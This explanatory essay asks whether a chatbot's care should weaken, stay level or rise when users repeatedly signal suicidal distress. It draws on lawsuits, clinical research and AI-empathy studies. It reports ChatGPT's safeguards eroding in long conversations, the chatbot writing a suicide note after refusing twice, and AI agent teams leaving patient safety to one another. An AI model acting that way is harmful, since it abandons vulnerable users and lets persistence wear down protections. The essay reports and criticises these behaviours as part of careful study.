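# Should an AI assistant's care stay constant across repeated similar distress signals?

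## What it would mean for care to stay constant

Some people who use AI assistants such as ChatGPT write to them about suicide, self-harm or despair, and they often return to the subject, several times in one long conversation or repeatedly over months. Should the tenth such message get the same answer as the first, and does it? OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". In its example, ChatGPT correctly gives a user a suicide hotline number at the first mention of intent, but many messages later gives the same user an answer that violates those safeguards.

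A distress signal is anything a user writes that states or hints at a crisis, self-harm, suicidal thoughts or an emergency. Care is what the assistant observably does in response, whether or not it has feelings. For example, a reply that asks whether the user is safe counts as care.

OpenAI's statement appeared on the day the parents of a California teenager sued the company, as Watwe (2025) reported in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. It referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" without naming any. The teenager, Adam Raine, was sixteen when he died by suicide in April 2025. Matthew and Maria Raine's *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) makes seven legal claims, including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. In Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), the family's lawyers allege that ChatGPT "validated, encouraged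 and assisted" their son's planning over several months. According to the complaint, which Misaligned Mag's *Into the Chatbot Abyss* (2025) recounts, he began with schoolwork in September 2024, turned to personal matters late that autumn, and then raised suicide repeatedly until his death.

OpenAI denies responsibility and, in its answer to the court, blames "misuse" of the product (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide*). It also argues that the chatbot suggested several times that the teenager seek help (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*). OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objects that the complaint quotes selected portions of the chats that need more context. The two accounts could both be true, since one log could contain many suggestions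 to seek help and, later, an answer that should never have appeared. OpenAI's own example follows that pattern, but whether this case does is for the court to settle.

An order of 3 February in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) grouped the case with eleven other suits against OpenAI. In August a judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that four more private suits followed in October and will probably join the group, and that eight state attorneys general sued separately the same week.

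Lawsuits are poor evidence of how common such conversations are. The newest estimate, from NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), is that more than 1.35 million people a week express suicidal plans or intent to ChatGPT. NPR multiplied two figures from OpenAI. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have a conversation with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million. NPR's estimate is reliable only if the share measured in October 2025 still held the following summer.

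The share itself is uncertain, as OpenAI acknowledged, because rare events are hard to count. If 1,500 of a million users show such signs, a detector that catches all of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest will report about 2,500. Detectors also miss people, so the true figure could be well above or below the published one. The count covers only one company's product, and it leaves out how many of those people had written the same thing before, which matters most here.

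### How a chatbot processes a conversation

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one word or piece of a word at a time. Each message, from the user or the assistant, is a turn. When the user sends the twenty-first turn, the software passes it to the model along with the twenty earlier turns as a single document, and the model computes its reply from the whole document. All the text the model receives is its context. The depth is the number of turns before the message the model is answering, which is twenty here.

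The context usually begins with a system prompt, in which the company running the service sets the assistant's role and rules. Users do not normally see it. It might tell the model to act as a mathematics tutor and to give a crisis line to anyone who mentions suicide. The system prompt stays the same length as the conversation grows, so fifty words of instruction may be most of the context at the second turn but a tiny fraction by the two-hundredth.

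Safety training happens before the public uses the model. Developers adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what reply a given context produces, until it replies to dangerous or distressed messages the way they want. Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models to refuse to give instructions for self-harm and to shift into supportive language. It also trains ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to professional help, such as the 988 line in the United States or Samaritans in Britain.

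A conversation does not change a model's parameters, so a model has the same parameters at the three-hundredth turn as at the second. If its care has weakened, the most obvious explanation is the accumulated text, and this kind of change is called in-context drift. Chance is another possible explanation. Most chatbots choose among likely continuations partly at random, so one weak reply late in a conversation is little evidence of drift. Other parts of the product can also affect the replies. ChatGPT has separate classifiers, programs that screen replies and block some of them, and by October 2025 OpenAI was moving sensitive conversations from some models to others that it considered safer. A user may therefore finish a conversation with a different model from the one that began it.

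A model starts each new conversation without the context of earlier ones, unless a memory feature adds stored notes or earlier messages. Without memory, if someone writes about suicide on Monday and opens a new conversation on Tuesday, the model's input contains nothing about Monday. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) points out that a request that looks harmless by itself can mean something quite different after what the person wrote the day before. The company now has a model write short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs for such cases.

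### The parts of care

To ask whether care stayed constant is to ask about several things at once, and they can come apart. A full response to a distress signal has six parts:

1. Recognising the signal. The reply treats the message as a possible sign of distress, and not as a figure of speech or a routine request.
2. Expressing concern, in words that respond to what the person wrote.
3. Asking about safety: whether the person is thinking of suicide, or is in danger now.
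4. Inviting the person to go on, usually with an open question.
5. Referring to outside help. A referral can be to a crisis line, a doctor or a friend.
6. Withholding dangerous help, including help that would be innocent if someone else had asked for it.

Suppose a student is working on a job application with a chatbot and writes, in the third turn, that some nights it would be easier not to be here. The chatbot sets the application aside and treats the remark as a possible sign of suicidal thoughts. It offers sympathy, asks whether the student is safe tonight and what those nights have been like, and gives the number of a crisis line. In the forty-first turn, with the application nearly finished, the student writes almost the same sentence and also asks for a stronger closing paragraph. This time the chatbot offers one sentence of sympathy, gives the crisis line again, and writes the paragraph.

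The second reply still recognizes the student's distress, expresses concern and refers them to help, but it no longer asks about their safety or invites them to say more. The student asked for nothing dangerous, so the assistant never had to withhold anything. An evaluator who checked only for a crisis number would score the two replies the same and miss that the second almost closes the subject.

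The shorter reply's length doesn't by itself make it wrong. If the student had written in the thirtieth turn that a sister was on her way over and that the two of them had already called the line, a brief answer might be better. But if nothing has changed except that the student has said it before, a reply that offers less needs to be justified.

In real conversations, too, some parts of care can be present while others are missing or fail. NPR read the nearly 1,800 pages that Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst, had exchanged with ChatGPT before she died by suicide in February 2025. When she disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot showed concern by praising her courage and referred her to help in a six-step plan that included the 988 line. Her mother, Laura Reiley, said it did not assess Rottenberg's risk and thought the bulleted advice was easy to ignore. ChatGPT twice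 refused to write a suicide note for Rottenberg, then wrote it when she asked a third time. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who reviewed the log for NPR, observed that the chatbot responded to the request but not necessarily to the state of mind behind it. She would have talked about the suicidal thoughts first.

The log shows that a chatbot can keep making referrals while another part of its care fails. But it is one person's log, from a model since replaced, and it cannot show how often this happens. OpenAI has since estimated that its newer models stay over 95% reliable in long conversations that it picked for their difficulty. The log also contains two kinds of repetition that are easy to confuse. Rottenberg repeated a disclosure, which calls for recognition and concern each time, and a request, which puts pressure on the chatbot to stop refusing.

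Judging the parts of a reply separately may also be easier than judging the whole. When clinicians rated replies for OpenAI as desirable or undesirable, they agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time. Raters would probably disagree less about whether a reply asked about safety, which is a narrower judgment, but they will still disagree about whether the question was a good one.

### Three kinds of repetition

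The student with the job application repeats a distress signal within one conversation. When the model answers the second remark, its context includes the first remark, the first reply, and everything in between. The model therefore has the information it needs to connect the two remarks, but the same context also contains whatever might cause its care to drift.

Adam Raine and Sophie Rottenberg each used ChatGPT for months, and people who do that may open many separate conversations. Without memory, an assistant treats each disclosure as the first, even if the person has written the same sentence on thirty nights. Its care cannot wear down from one conversation to the next, but its concern cannot build up either. With memory, either can happen. In August 2025, OpenAI was working on enabling a model to still respond appropriately if someone expressed suicidal intent in one chat and later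 began another.

Similar signals also come from different people. More than a million people send them each week, so many must write nearly the same words. A crisis line counsellor who takes forty calls in a shift is tired from the earlier calls by the time she answers the last. The analogy with a tired human helper does not apply to a model that serves forty people in separate conversations, because it carries nothing from one conversation to the next and the last person receives exactly what the first did.

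The problem also arises for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, when they work through a queue in a single context. Suppose a charity has an agent sort its overnight inbox. As the agent opens each message, the earlier messages and its replies to them stay in the context. The fortieth writer may never have told anyone before, but the agent has already read a long run of similar messages. If its care has drifted by then, this writer receives less of it despite having repeated nothing. The charity could prevent this by giving every message a fresh context, but the agent could then no longer notice that messages seven and thirty-one came from the same person.

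There are three main positions on how an assistant should respond to repeated distress signals. Constant care is the view that no part of care should weaken merely because similar signals came before, so the assistant should ask the student about safety in the forty-first turn just as it should in the third. Rising concern is the view that signals add up, so a second remark about not being here should make the assistant more cautious and attentive than the first did. Changed response is the view that concern may stay level but the assistant should not simply repeat the same help, since a student who passed over the crisis line once may need to hear something else.

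## The case for care that does not fall, and what wears down human helpers

On the constant care view, the weaker reply that the student with the job application got in the forty-first turn was a defect. The argument for that has four steps:

1. A person's need does not shrink because they have voiced it before.
2. Human helpers respond less to some repeated appeals, but for reasons that lie in the helper, such as exhaustion or the belief that someone else will act.
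3. A machine need not share those reasons.
4. So if a machine's care falls merely because similar signals came before, the fall is a defect.

Repeating a message does not by itself reduce a person's need. Need can fall between two messages because the person has slept, a friend has called, or writing it down helped, but the assistant can ask about such changes. A second message also shows that the trouble was still there when the person wrote it. The same need may call for a different kind of help the second time, since somebody who already has the number of a crisis line may need something else.

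The claim about human helpers is easier to get wrong, because it depends on why they respond less to repeated appeals. If nurses and friends do so because they have correctly learned that a repeated appeal means less, they are using good judgement, and a machine might be right to copy them. Researchers have described several kinds of decline in how people respond, and most have little to do with one person saying the same thing again.

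### Exhaustion

Carla Joinson wrote about compassion fatigue in 1992, describing nurses worn down by daily hospital emergencies. The psychologist Charles Figley wrote a book about it in 1995 and called it "the cost of caring". He argued that people who treat or listen to trauma victims can develop symptoms much like those of trauma. They may become numb or irritable, find it hard to concentrate, and lose some of their ability to feel empathy.

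Nobody can say with much confidence how common this is. Published estimates for health workers range from 16% to 85%, probably as much because the questionnaires differ as because the jobs do. The questionnaires also measure how staff feel, and a nurse can feel numb and still ask a patient every question she should. Researchers have linked burnout and compassion fatigue in intensive care to more medical errors and less satisfied patients, but short staffing could cause all of these. Young doctors and nurses seem to be at higher risk than older ones, which doesn't fit the idea that caring slowly drains a reserve, unless the most exhausted staff have already left the job.

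In *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, the neuroscientist Tania Singer (2025) argues that "empathic distress fatigue" would be a better name than "compassion fatigue". She separates three responses to suffering. Empathy is feeling with another person while knowing that the feeling began with them. Empathic distress occurs when that distinction blurs and the other's suffering becomes one's own burden, which often makes people want to withdraw. Compassion is concern for the other person and a wish to help, without feeling the same pain. Singer argues that empathic distress exhausts people, while compassion makes them more resilient.

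The evidence began with brain scans of one man, the Buddhist monk Matthieu Ricard. In the scanner, he thought about neglected children he had seen in a documentary about an orphanage. When he tried only to share their pain, he reported great distress, and activity appeared in brain regions that usually respond to other people's pain. When he turned to compassion, he reported warmth and concern, and activity appeared in regions that usually respond to reward.

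Singer, Olga Klimecki and colleagues then tried to produce the same difference in people who had never meditated. *A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes* reports that 25 healthy women took a one-day course in empathy and later another in compassion, while 28 others took two matching courses in memory. After the empathy course, videos of people suffering made the women feel worse. After the compassion course, their negative feelings returned to their starting level and their positive feelings rose.

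These results fit Singer's account but don't prove it. The researchers did not assign the women to the two groups at random, and every woman in the first group learned empathy before compassion, so the order may have affected the results. How much each woman practised made no difference to any outcome. The study also measured feelings and brain activity while the women watched short videos, a very different situation from the end of a night shift.

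A randomised trial, *Effects of compassion training on brain responses to suffering others* (Ashar, Andrews-Hanna and colleagues, 2021), comes closer to testing repetition. It divided 57 adults among three four-week programmes. Everyone heard one short, true story of a suffering person each day, from a set of twelve, so they heard each story more than twice on average. One group also practised compassion meditation for about twenty minutes a day. A second took a saline nasal spray, believing it contained a hormone that increases compassion. The third only listened to the stories.

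The meditators developed a stronger response to the stories than the people who only listened, in a brain region that researchers connect with warmth and affiliation. The difference between the meditators and the nasal spray group appeared only at a looser statistical threshold, and Ashar and colleagues concluded that expectation explains part of the effect. How people responded to hearing about the same people again therefore depended partly on what they did while listening and, probably, on what they expected to feel.

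Compassion isn't free, though. Julian Scheffer, Daryl Cameron and Michael Inzlicht reported in 2022 that people often avoid it when they have the choice, because it takes mental effort. That conflicts with the idea that only shared distress is tiring. Still, whether the cost comes from distress or from effort, it falls on the helper, as the argument for constant care requires. (Whether "fatigue" describes anything that happens in a language model is a separate question, about how models process long contexts.)

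But compassion fatigue builds up over months and across many patients. A worn-out nurse may give less to the last patient of the week, even if that patient has never asked for help before. Compassion fatigue is therefore evidence that helpers wear down, but it doesn't establish whether they give less to a person because that person has already asked.

### The patient who comes back

Hospital staff sometimes respond worse to a person who returns with the same trouble. In 2012 Kate Saunders and colleagues reviewed 74 studies of what clinical staff know and think about people who self-harm. General hospital staff, especially doctors, held largely negative attitudes to these patients, particularly those who had harmed themselves repeatedly. Staff viewed people who self-harm less favourably than other patients, except those who misused alcohol or drugs.

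Psychiatric staff were more positive, although they presumably see at least as much repeated self-harm. If exposure alone reduced sympathy, their attitudes should be the worst. They may have chosen the work because they were already sympathetic, but training also improved attitudes and knowledge in every group of staff, so much of the problem seems to lie in what staff know and expect. Negative attitudes don't necessarily mean worse treatment, since a doctor who resents a patient may still ask the right questions.

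Some of the best data on repetition come from a less emotional setting, medical record software. It shows clinicians warnings and reminders, and they override many of them, a problem known as alert fatigue. In 2017 Jessica Ancker and colleagues published an analysis of the records of 112 primary-care clinicians. The likelihood that a clinician would accept a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit, and by 10% with each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. Workload by itself made no detectable difference, and clinicians did not become less responsive to a newly introduced alert over time.

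Repeated reminders got a weaker response here, but perhaps for a good reason. A clinician who considered a reminder in March and decided against it learns nothing when the software shows it again in April. A repeated message sometimes carries less information, so the claim that the reasons for a weaker response always lie in the helper is too strong. Distress signals are different, because software repeats a reminder whatever state the patient is in that day, while a person who writes again about suicide is reporting how things are now. A helper who treats that message like a repeated reminder will miss what is new in it.

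### Many victims and many helpers

Two other well-known declines are easy to confuse with a weakening response to repetition. Compassion fade is the tendency to feel less, and give less, as the number of people in need grows. Daniel Västfjäll, Paul Slovic and colleagues reported in 2014 that sympathy and donations were both greatest for a single child in need and began to fall at two. By the same logic, the 1.35 million people in NPR's weekly estimate may move a reader less than one woman's chat log. But someone who writes ten times is still one person, so compassion fade gives no reason to expect the tenth message to move anyone less than the first.

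The bystander effect depends on how many people could help. In 1968 John Darley and Bibb Latané put students in New York alone in small rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. One participant, whose voice was actually a recording, then seemed to have a seizure. Among students who thought nobody else could hear the seizure, 85% went for help before it ended. The share fell to 62% among those who believed one other person was listening and 31% among those who believed four were. The students who stayed in their rooms were still concerned, and many were trembling or sweating when the experimenter came in.

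If five listeners each act independently with a probability of 31%, the victim's chance of getting help from at least one of them is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%, almost the same as with a single listener. In 2011, Peter Fischer and colleagues pooled studies with more than 7,700 participants and confirmed that a person is less likely to help when others are present, although the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. Richard Philpot and colleagues later watched street-camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander stepped in about nine times out of ten, and this was more likely when more people were there.

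Bystanders hold back largely because they believe that someone else will act or already has. Telling the same friend the same thing ten times adds no bystanders, so the bystander effect cannot explain why the friend's response weakens. It could become relevant after a referral, because a friend who has passed on a crisis line's number may assume that the crisis line has taken over and leave the next message to its staff.

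### Diffusion of responsibility among AI agents

Psychologists call this spreading of the duty to act "diffusion of responsibility," and a recent experiment found something like it in AI agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to a single agent and to teams of agents running on the same model. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions called for catching at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

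In the basic team, one agent managed the project, splitting the program into eight modules and giving one to each of eight coders. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two.

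To find out why, the researchers had another model read the agents' transcripts. Teams were less likely to test the whole program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix the harm when they did notice. A statistical analysis attributed 84% of the gap to these three behaviours. The model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. Teams behaved similarly on another job, building a news recommender that would avoid misinformation, but this behaviour consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one of the five models.

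Having the agents review one another's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one agent responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it. This fits the diagnosis, since the lead cannot treat a dangerous result as another agent's responsibility.

The tasks in this study were software engineering and consulting proposals, not crises. Nobody wrote to the agents in distress, and all the models came from Anthropic. The agents' reasons may also have differed from those of Darley and Latané's students. The agents tended to stay within the work the manager had assigned them. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that this can be sensible, because agents that exceed their instructions cause other problems.

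The study matters to the argument for constant care because it shows that AI agents can fail as people do without sharing their weaknesses. The agents had no shift to get through and no embarrassment to avoid, yet they still left responsibility to one another. A support service might use one agent to sort messages, another to write replies and a third to check them, and each might leave the question about safety to the others. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test such a service, but an operator would be unwise to assume that it will be caring just because each agent is.

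### The argument from tirelessness

*In praise of empathic AI*, published by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues in February 2024, makes the positive case for machines. It sets aside whether a machine can have empathy and asks how its expressions of empathy affect the person who receives them. People tire of empathising, the paper notes, and they favour their own group and avoid strangers. When the four researchers tried ChatGPT with prompts modelled on classic psychology experiments, it expressed empathy consistently, without decline, and showed neither bias.

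That is thin evidence for a claim about repetition, because it comes from the authors' own exchanges with an early version of one chatbot. Williams and Rosman (2025), in *Heartificial Intelligence*, reached a similar conclusion with more systematic methods. They gave eleven language models standard psychological tests. The best models outscored people at working out what others thought and felt. On a questionnaire about sharing other people's feelings, GPT-4o scored 14, against about 44 for psychology undergraduates. Williams and Rosman inferred that models can give consistent emotional support without the risk of fatigue. But they ran each test in a separate session. This is good practice for comparing scores, though it also removes the accumulated text that might cause a model's care to drift.

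A person's own state often interferes with how well they read someone else. Two papers build on this difference between people and machines, which is a better reason to expect machines to be steady than either set of tests. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) describes AI systems as patient and free of the emotional labour that felt empathy requires of a person, although it also lists the absence of felt empathy as a concern. According to *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026), a companion chatbot's empathic replies are unusually well calibrated partly because the chatbot feels nothing. If Singer is right that sharing others' distress is what exhausts people, the argument is stronger, because a chatbot can do everything that counts as care here without sharing anyone's distress.

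All this supports the claim that a machine's care need not decline for the reasons human care does, but it doesn't show that a machine's care stays constant. In-context drift, for example, could weaken it without any fatigue.

A machine without the human excuses for doing less could still be justified in doing less, so a decline in its care need not be a defect. An excuse lessens the blame for doing something badly, whereas a justification shows that it was right to do it. A counsellor who gives the last caller of the night a poor answer because she is exhausted has only an excuse, since nobody thinks the caller deserved less. Resentment is also only an excuse, as is the mistaken belief that someone else will act.

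Human helpers often have a reason to do less for someone who comes back, because their time is scarce. A nurse with a full waiting room may be right to spend less time on a patient she saw yesterday, and a helpline can justify limiting frequent callers so that other people can get through. A chatbot that answers each user separately does not have to take attention from one to give it to another, so only new information, such as the sister's visit, can justify a briefer reply. The fact that the student wrote the same thing before does not justify one, so the argument for constant care holds.

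### Is care worth less when it costs nothing?

The psychologist Anat Perry has objected to this kind of praise for machines. In a 2023 article, she argued that people value human empathy because it is demanding and finite. A friend who stays on the phone at midnight has given up sleep, and the sacrifice shows that the caller matters. AI, Perry wrote, "entails no emotional or time cost", so its empathy cannot show that the recipient is important to anyone. If she is right, the tirelessness that makes constant care possible also makes it less meaningful. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* (Tagesson and Stenseke, 2024) quotes and disputes her article. Perry repeated the point in a talk covered by a student newspaper (The Justice, *Psychology department colloquium*, 2026), where she said that people value human empathy more partly because human energy is limited.

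Experiments in a paper Perry co-wrote partly support her. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 people described emotional situations from their own lives. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a human had written theirs. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive. People also thought less of a reply when they suspected that a human had used AI to help with it.

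When people compare replies actually written by an AI with replies written by a person, they often rate the AI's as more compassionate or empathic. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) asked 556 people to compare replies to personal stories. The participants judged the AI's replies more compassionate than even those of trained crisis responders, but they were outside judges who did not need comfort themselves. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* separated the effect of who wrote medical advice from the effect of who readers believed wrote it. Readers rated a chatbot's replies as more empathic than a physician's, whoever they thought had written them. They also gave higher ratings to replies they believed came from a physician, and the two effects were additive.

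In the first of four studies in Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht's *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026), 152 participants imagined themselves in painful situations, such as arriving to find that their father had died, and picked a reply from one of two decks, truthfully marked "human" and "AI". They picked the human deck 57% of the time, and the share was between 57% and 62% in the other studies. Yet they rated the AI's replies higher, by about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale in the first study. When the human replies came from a carefully selected set, some of them written by crisis responders, the difference shrank to about 0.2 points. In the last study, people described events from their own lives and got replies written for them, and they rated the AI's replies about a quarter of a point higher.

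The same studies also tested Perry's point about effort. As her account implies, the more effort people saw in a reply, the more empathic they thought it was and the more it made them feel heard. This held for both human and AI replies, though the link was stronger for the human ones. But in all four studies, people saw more effort in the AI's replies. Wenger and colleagues aren't sure why. Participants may have judged the AI as if it were a person, or a long, attentive reply may simply look like work. People also rated only the replies they had chosen to receive, and they may have chosen the AI when they expected it to do well.

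Tagesson and Stenseke offer a different reply, that care can be valuable whatever the recipient thinks of it. A parent's empathy does a child good even if the child doubts it, and therapy can help people who distrust therapists. They also cite an experiment in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic. They doubt that anyone hugged as a result would have valued the hug less. These are reasonable examples, but the hugs came from people who could have chosen not to give them. Perry's objection concerns a helper who gives up nothing, whereas parents and therapists give up a good deal.

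The helper's effort matters to only some parts of care. Asking whether someone is safe tonight works if the person answers truthfully, and a crisis line number works no matter who supplies it. Refusing to help someone plan a suicide protects them even if refusing takes no effort. Perry's objection applies mainly to expressions of concern. The nine studies by Rubin and colleagues are consistent with this, since the human label helped most with replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. So even if the objection is right about what a chatbot's sympathy is worth, it gives no reason for a chatbot to stop asking about safety after the tenth disclosure.

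The objection also gives no reason to let even sympathy decline. If a chatbot's concern is worth little because it takes no effort, that is equally true of the first reply and the tenth. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review, reports that people prefer human empathy even when they have to wait for it, but someone who writes at three in the morning may have nobody to wait for. A weaker reply from the chatbot does not make human help more available to that person.

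Inzlicht and colleagues raise a more practical worry, that people who become used to empathy that never runs out may find their friends cold by comparison and withdraw from them. That would be serious for someone in distress, who may need those friends. They also warn that unconditional empathy could encourage harmful behaviour. This second worry is easier to address, because withholding dangerous help is one of the parts of care that must not weaken. Constant care also requires the assistant to keep referring people to others, including friends, but whether this offsets the appeal of a listener that never tires is an empirical question. Wenger and colleagues leave open how people come to value AI empathy over repeated interactions, which cannot be learned by studying one exchange at a time.

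Perry's newer version of the objection is about what empathy predicts. In a 2026 conference talk, *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*, she described empathy as a signal of how someone will behave in future, which loses credibility when it takes no effort. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) adds that real human empathy changes what people expect about closeness and later commitment. A chatbot will not visit a user in hospital, so its concern cannot signal the same commitment as a friend's. But it does lead the user to expect the same concern in response to the next message. Only the chatbot's later replies, not effort, can make that expectation true, so a chatbot that is warm in the third turn and perfunctory in the forty-first has misled the person who relied on it.

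## The case for concern that rises as signals accumulate

On the rising concern view, it would be a mistake for an assistant to answer the tenth distress signal exactly as it answered the first, even though doing so could meet the standard of constant care. A reply suited to a stranger would ignore what the assistant has learned about the person from the previous nine signals. Someone who has brought up suicide ten times is probably in greater danger than someone who has done so once.

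The position is strongest when the signals differ. Suppose the student with the job application mentions in the fifth turn that she has stopped sleeping, and in the twentieth that she has cancelled a weekend with her sister. In the thirtieth she doubts she will be around to hear back about the job, and in the forty-first she writes that it would be easier not to be here. Many people send a message like the last one. After the other three, though, it seems she is getting worse, and an assistant that judged each message separately would miss that.

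In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a viewpoint in *JMIR Mental Health*, Hamilton Morrin and colleagues (2026) argue that risk in chatbot conversations often builds this way and rarely appears at a single tipping point. They are concerned with a minority of users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. Some of the harm, such as lost sleep and withdrawal from other people, can happen even if the chatbot writes nothing that looks unsafe. They suggest that looking only at the chatbot's output is like aiming an alcohol programme only at people who already have jaundice. OpenAI's safety summaries rely on a similar idea.

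The article is an argument, not a study. Its examples of people in decline come largely from publicly reported cases, which reporters and lawyers noticed because they ended badly. The cases leave out people who wrote about despair for three weeks and then felt better, so the cases cannot show how often repeated distress signals lead to a crisis.

### How much a repeated signal adds

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much repetition should raise concern. It multiplies the odds that a claim is true by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the new evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

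Suppose, for illustration, that one in every hundred people in conversations like the student's is in acute danger, meaning that they are likely to attempt suicide within days. The odds of acute danger are then 1 to 99. Suppose also that someone in acute danger is three times as likely as anyone else to send a certain kind of distress signal. One such signal changes the odds to 3 to 99, a probability of about 3%. The effect of further signals depends on how the signals are related.

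| Signals so far | Odds, if the signals are independent | Probability, if independent | Probability, if each restates the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 3 to 99 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 9 to 99 | 8% | 3% |
| 3 | 27 to 99 | 21% | 3% |

Signals are independent if, once we know whether a person is in danger, sending one makes them no more likely to send another. At the other extreme, everyone who sends the first signal also sends the second and third, whether or not they are in danger, so the later signals add no evidence of danger.

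Repeated distress signals fall between independent evidence and pure copies. They aren't independent, because the same person is writing about the same trouble, and some people repeat everything they say. If they were independent, ten mentions of suicide would put the probability of an attempt within days at 99.8%, which is implausibly high. But a restatement usually adds some evidence, because it shows that the trouble has lasted and often includes a new detail. If the second and third signals each multiplied the odds by 1.5 instead of 3, the probability after three would be about 6%.

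How much each message should change the odds depends on what the person writes and when, so an assistant can't estimate the odds correctly just by counting signals. Repeating a sentence within five minutes adds very little, repeating it three weeks later adds more, and a first mention of a plan may matter more than either. Some messages should lower the odds, for instance if the student writes that she said it out of habit and has slept well all week. The assistant's own behaviour also affects how many signals it sees. A person may repeat a remark because the first reply ignored it, and an assistant that asks about suicidal thoughts every few turns will collect more distress signals than one that asks once.

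### What repeated self-harm predicts

The best clinical evidence on repetition is about acts of self-harm, which are far more serious than messages. Carroll, Metcalfe and Gunnell (2014), in *Hospital Presenting Self-Harm and Risk of Fatal and Non-Fatal Repetition*, drew on 177 papers about people who went to hospital or a doctor after harming themselves. They estimated that 1.6% died by suicide within a year and 3.9% within five years. Citing earlier research, they add that people who come to hospital more than once for self-harm have about twice the later suicide risk of those who come once.

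Their own data only partly support that. In the groups where more patients had harmed themselves before, more did so again within a year (19.6%, against 15.2% in the other groups), but the suicide rates were nearly the same (1.9% and 1.7%). Comparing whole groups is a crude test, though, because it doesn't show which patients in a group died.

A later cohort study, *Discharged from the emergency department following hospital-presented self-harm*, followed individual patients and found a steeper pattern. The risk of another hospital visit for self-harm within twelve months rose with each earlier visit. For patients with four or more earlier visits, the risk was about nine times that of the comparison group. This is good evidence that repeated self-harm predicts more self-harm, but the study's outcome was not suicide.

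Ribeiro, Franklin and colleagues (2016), in *Self-injurious thoughts and behaviors as risk factors for future suicide ideation*, came closer to measuring the likelihood ratio in the Bayes example. They pooled 172 studies that followed people over time. A history of self-injurious thoughts or behaviour had a likelihood ratio of 1.77 for a later suicide attempt and 1.57 for death by suicide, both well below the 3 in the example. A ratio of 1.77 would raise a 1% probability to only 1.8%. The number of past attempts predicted further attempts but did not clearly predict death, for which there were only eight estimates.

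Most people who score high on such measures never attempt suicide. Ribeiro and colleagues calculated that even their strongest predictor, a history of self-injury without suicidal intent, would raise an average American's yearly chance of an attempt from about 0.3% to about 1.3%. Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues (2017), in *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors*, extended the analysis to 365 studies covering fifty years and every kind of risk factor. No category of factor predicted suicidal thoughts, attempts or deaths much better than chance, and prediction had not improved over that time.

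These results count against any assistant that treats a second mention of suicide as a sign that an attempt is coming, but they are weaker evidence against rising concern itself. The studies mostly tested one factor at a time, and Franklin and colleagues point out that researchers rarely examined several together, whereas rising concern depends on the combination. The studies also used the wrong time scale, with an average follow-up of nearly seven years in the 2016 analysis and fewer than 1% of the results covering less than a month. A factor that predicts little about the next seven years might predict more about tonight, but nobody has measured this for messages to a chatbot.

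Newcomers also warrant full attention, even though prediction is weak. In the same 2016 analysis, having no history of self-injurious thoughts or behaviour multiplied the odds of an attempt by 0.84, a small reduction. An assistant that reserved its full attention for people with a long record would therefore fail many people who are writing for the first time. The first message should receive the level of concern that constant care requires, and concern should rise from there.

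### When nothing happened the last nine times

Someone could use the same nine messages to argue for less concern. The person survived to write a tenth, so perhaps messages like these do not lead to an attempt.

Repeated messages without a suicide attempt are some evidence that the writer is at lower risk. Suppose half the people who write such messages have a 10% chance of attempting suicide after each one, and the other half have a 1% chance. If we know nothing else about a writer, the chance is 5.5%. After nine messages without an attempt, the writer is more likely to belong to the safer half, and the chance falls to about 3.7%. This evidence is weaker when attempts are rarer. If both risks were ten times smaller, nine messages without an attempt would lower the chance only from 0.55% to 0.53%.

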